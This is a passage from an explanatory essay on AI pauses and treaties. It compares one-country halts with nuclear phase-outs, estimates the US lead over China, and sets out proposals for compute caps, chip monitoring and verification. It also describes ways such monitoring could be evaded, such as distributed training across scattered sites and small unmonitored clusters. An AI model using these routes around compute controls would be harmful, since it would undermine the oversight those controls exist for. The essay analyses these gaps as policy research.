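R is the expected value, in money, of the harm the country fears. C is the cost to the country of stopping. The share s is the fraction of R that disappears if only this country stops.

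Suppose voters think a reactor has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost 1 trillion euros. Both figures are far worse than the historical record. The expected damage is then 1 billion euros a year. If a plant across the border adds another 250 million, the total expected damage, R, is 1.25 billion, and the share removed by closing the home reactor, s, is 80%. If closing it costs 500 million a year, about what the estimates for Germany imply for each reactor, the country gains by stopping alone.

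If we use the historical record instead of voters' fears, and assume one accident per 10,000 reactor-years at the 180 billion euros that Fukushima cost, the home reactor's expected damage falls to 18 million euros a year. Closing it then costs more than the damage it prevents, but s is still 80%. People who argue about reactors disagree about R and have rarely needed to argue about s. If the neighbor agreed to close its plant too, s would rise only from 80% to 100%, which helps explain why no country waited for a treaty before leaving nuclear power.

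A town that votes against a data center is in the same position. Its vote removes nearly all of the noise and the strain on local water, whatever other towns do, so s is close to 100% for the complaints most opponents make. For the danger that someone somewhere builds an uncontrollable AI, s is practically zero.

The United States, where most frontier AI is developed, falls between the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt, so they have some reason to play down what a national one would do.

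Suppose that a five-year worldwide halt would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that the government counts only its own 340 million people and values each life at $8 million. R is then about $27 trillion. If the benefit is proportional to the length of the delay, a six-month delay makes s equal to 6/60, or 10%.

| Who stops for five years | Delay to the world's frontier | s | s × R |
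|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 6 months | 10% | $2.7 trillion |
| The United States and China | 24 months | 40% | $11 trillion |
| Nearly all countries, with some cheating | 54 months | 90% | $24 trillion |

The earlier estimates of what a five-year halt would cost Americans ranged from $1.5 trillion to $11 trillion. The benefit of stopping alone is greater than the low estimate but far less than the high one. The benefit of an agreement with China is about equal to the high estimate, and the benefit of a worldwide agreement is more than twice that estimate.

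People who expect very little danger would reject all three versions, and people who expect a great deal would accept any of them. At the high cost, a worldwide halt is worthwhile if it would cut the risk by at least about 0.45 percentage points, while stopping alone is worthwhile only if a worldwide halt would cut the risk by at least about 4 points. Voters whose estimates fall between those two figures should want an agreement and oppose a national halt, which is a consistent position.

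The calculation leaves out several things that could change s. It would fall, possibly below zero, if the company that took over the lead were more careless than the one that stopped. If s were below zero, no value of R could justify stopping alone. It would rise if foreign companies depended on American models for their own progress. C also changes, because a country that stops alone loses the technology and also loses customers to foreign competitors.

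### Heninger's ordinary stop

Heninger thinks nuclear history shows that people are wrong to expect a long AI pause to require something drastic. In 1978, people called nuclear power the energy of the future, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was three years old. Someone told then that no American reactor begun from that point on would open until 2023 might have guessed that a nuclear war had destroyed American industry, that the economy had collapsed, or that a police state or a world authority had taken control of the technology.

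In Heninger's account, a regulator kept tightening its rules until new nuclear plants no longer made economic sense. National growth probably slowed somewhat as a result, but other industries kept innovating and most people hardly noticed. Heninger contrasts this with several well-known forecasts for a world without advanced AI. Scott Alexander, for example, gave humanity a more than even chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century without AI. Heninger agrees that pandemics and slow growth are real problems, but thinks the danger they pose is nowhere near that high and does not justify accepting the roughly 20% risk of extinction that Alexander attributed to AI.

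Heninger observes that most of an industry's innovation usually happens in a handful of cities. These clusters need educated people, capital, reliable courts and the prospect of profit, and they are hard to build. If regulation destroys one, it doesn't automatically reappear in another country. Copying an invention is much easier, because the design exists and is known to work. Heninger concludes that a government can prevent an invention far more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading.

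There is some support from other technologies. Western rules make it nearly impossible to run trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines sooner, but Heninger notes that theirs were less effective because the best medical research had stayed in the West. China arrested the one researcher known to have produced gene-edited babies. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, many fewer than could build them. Heninger concedes that biological weapons are an awkward case, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and kept developing them.

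AI also has features that make it easier to control. Some stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or two companies, and only a few developers can train a leading model, so a government would have few firms to regulate. Training takes so much equipment that it is hard to hide. The United States can apply its laws to its own citizens and companies abroad. Heninger also expects algorithmic progress to slow sharply during a long pause. However, Heninger grants that AI researchers can work from anywhere, that software is easy to send, and that whoever adopts powerful AI may gain an enormous advantage.

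Heninger limits the claim because most of the examples are pauses of about 50 years, which provide some evidence about a pause of 100 years but very little about one of 1,000. To last that long, an institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and Heninger doubts that a police state would do this better than an ordinary regulator.

### Whether a ban needs the whole world

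Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*), thinks an indefinite pause would eventually fail without something like a worldwide police state. He expects that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would in time let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, warns that a world government strong enough to enforce such a pause could become a permanent tyranny, which Belrose regards as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

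They disagree with Heninger less than it appears. Matthew Barnett has accepted that existing institutions might hold AI back for about 50 years by gradually tightening rules, and Heninger claims little more than that. The main dispute is over what happens while one country tightens its rules.

Nuclear power offers evidence for both sides, because the technology did move to a country that wanted it, but the move took decades. Germany had developed a pebble-bed reactor, which holds its fuel in thousands of billiard-ball-sized spheres, and closed its last one in 1989. Chinese engineers took up the design and put a commercial version into service in December 2023, eight months after Germany shut its last reactors. The American company Westinghouse designed the AP1000 reactor, but the first one to run was in China in 2018, five years before the first American one, Vogtle 3 in Georgia.

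A pebble-bed reactor arrived in 2023 instead of 1995, probably in part because other countries had little reason to hurry. As Koomey and Hultman argue, weak demand did much to end American reactor orders. Nobody lost a war or a market because of the delay. By contrast, AI companies everywhere are trying to be first.

The argument about clusters also depends on the leading cluster having no close rival. In 1978 the United States and Europe had most of the world's reactor engineers, and China had not opened a commercial nuclear plant, whereas AI already has a second cluster.

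### How far behind China is

If the United States alone stopped, the pause would in effect last until Chinese developers caught up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have made every leading model since 2023, as measured by an index that combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Gap |
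|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023, combined index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI (2026), a US government testing center | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek itself, cited by the think tank CFR | The same model | 3–6 months |
| The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) | Scores of the best models | 2.7% |
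| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | Scores of the best models | About 3% |

A 3% lead on a scoreboard can amount to half a year when companies release a better model every few months, so the percentages and the months need not conflict. The months matter more for a country thinking of stopping. The figures from Epoch AI and CAISI deserve more trust than those from China Daily, a state newspaper, and DeepSeek, which was describing its own product.

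The size of America's lead also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in tests of building websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset estimates putting China six to 12 months behind. A week later British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, it never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Hacking is closer than web design to what people fear from AI, so America still led on the measure that matters here.

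Nobody knows whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is closing. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described both countries as racing ahead in September while voicing concern about the risks. CFR thinks the American lead may be growing, because American companies use their own AI to speed up the next model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lead at up to nine months. The same report lists American export controls on chips among the pressures on Chinese companies, along with a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

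If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, an American halt would slow them too. They could copy American models until they caught up with the last one, but would then have to find further improvements themselves. A solitary halt might therefore gain more than the estimated six months. It could also gain less, because engineers who lost their jobs in California could continue their work abroad.

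### Foreign models and foreign data centers

A country that stopped would not keep foreign AI out. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable downloadable models have trailed the leading private ones by four months on average. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute estimated from 70 tests of hacking skills that recent downloadable models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

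If American companies froze their models, Americans could within months be using rented chips to run a foreign model that was at least as good. The government could forbid this, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. Italy, by contrast, imports its nuclear electricity through a limited number of power lines, which its government could in principle disconnect.

Companies could also move the work abroad. When Singapore paused data center construction, builders went across the strait to Johor, and in 2025 American companies joined plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. A ban that applied only in the United States would push more projects to places like these.

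The United States could limit AI development in other countries, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and Washington already controls their export. A halt that covered exports and the foreign data centers of American companies would therefore have a large effect abroad. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which produces most of those chips, also have influence out of proportion to their size. Spain and Ireland have no such leverage. Either could close all its data centers without noticeably reducing the danger from frontier AI, although closures might ease the strain on Ireland's electricity grid.

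Cutting off chips could also make China more determined to produce its own, and then the United States would lose its leverage. Peter Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated for this reason.

### A treaty with limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose to remove the competitive pressure altogether. Their draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a council that other countries could join. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), require permission and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train R1, a model it released in January 2025. Existing models could stay in service.

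To check compliance, governments would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Inspectors would have constant access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might show whether an owner was training a model or only running one.

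The two limits work together. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do little harm at first. But Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of three a year, the slowest rate given earlier. Even at that rate, in two years the same 16 chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, with under three months of training.

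For that reason the treaty would also restrict research, which no nuclear phase-out did on this scale. Sweden's "thought ban" covered the design of reactors inside Sweden. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher and others, 2026), based on the same draft treaty, deals with how countries could check one another. It leaves open which research to ban, but notes that governments might include methods for training a model across scattered sites, since those would defeat chip monitoring.

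Inspectors could also interview the researchers able to advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. If a government hired the best of them for a secret program, their absence would be noticeable. But Peter Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. He is somewhat encouraged by the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite their mutual distrust.

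Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, offers a similar plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive reports on computation directly from the hardware, and could lower the legal limit on computation as algorithms improved. Countries that signed would get technical help, while export controls would restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. This would give a government a reason to join even if it doesn't fear AI.

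Yudkowsky and Soares expect fewer holdouts. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to break the treaty, since the winner of the race would die with everyone else. In terms of the rule above, every country would face an enormous R and gain nothing by defecting. They still propose enforcing the treaty, with military force if a country refuses to stop, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

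Nuclear history is a reason to doubt that leaders will agree about R, since Germany, France and Britain drew different conclusions from Fukushima. The evidence about superintelligence is much harder to interpret than a reactor meltdown. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and some secrecy, and a risk that governments would misuse the power to monitor research.

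### How such a treaty would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when limits on frontier AI should end, an issue that never had to be settled in the German and Belgian phase-out laws. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specified the conditions under which the treaty would become unnecessary. They mostly set out how a country could leave early. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has left the Paris Agreement on climate twice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

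Finke's proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a five-year cap on training computation. During those years a new organization would work out what counts as adequate preparation for rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The nuclear exits of the 2010s lasted three to nine years, so five is within that range. Because the treaty has a set end date, it also doesn't rely on politicians to resist repeal, though Finke warns that companies could spend the time preparing to race again on the day the limit expires.

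Under Finke's proposed treaty, a country could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to match the legal limit and started building, members would need to be free of the treaty by the time it finished in order to stay ahead. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if every capable country signed. The clause exists because of the competition the treaty is supposed to end, but it also lets each member quickly resume competing. China is about seven months behind, so an American government that gave notice could resume training before Chinese companies caught up.

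Finke also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips. Reputation would then be the main deterrent to cheating, and that deterrent seems weak if a member believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

### What companies and governments have offered

The proposals with actual backing are much milder. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The letter sets no limits on anyone, but working chip monitoring would be one of those tools, and a treaty like Scher's would need it.

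In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

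American companies lead by about seven months, so they could wait 75 days once and still be ahead, whatever China did. But three such waits would take more than seven months, so if several generations of models appeared each year and Chinese companies never waited, the lead could disappear within a year or so. American companies would lose less ground if they used the time for other work. A delay this short could at least start without a treaty.

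The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November, is international but commits its signatories to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

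| Proposal | Who would be bound | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Ideally every country, led by the United States and China | Ceiling on training, monitored chips, research limits |
| Aguirre's agency | Countries that make advanced chips, then others | Adjustable limits on computation |
| Finke's agreement | NATO members and China | Ceiling on training for five years |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | A request that Washington help develop tools |
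| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers, under a national law | Testing, a government veto, waits of 60–90 days |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing in some cases, incident alerts |

Only Amodei's plan and the treaties would stop a company from training a model it wanted to train, and no country has adopted any of them.

Companies could in theory agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust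 experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit may well fail, since American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. But courts treat private agreements between competitors to limit output as among the clearest antitrust violations. The four German utilities avoided this problem in 2000 by signing their agreement with the government, and parliament then wrote it into law. AI companies could do the same, but the law would bind only the companies that government can reach.
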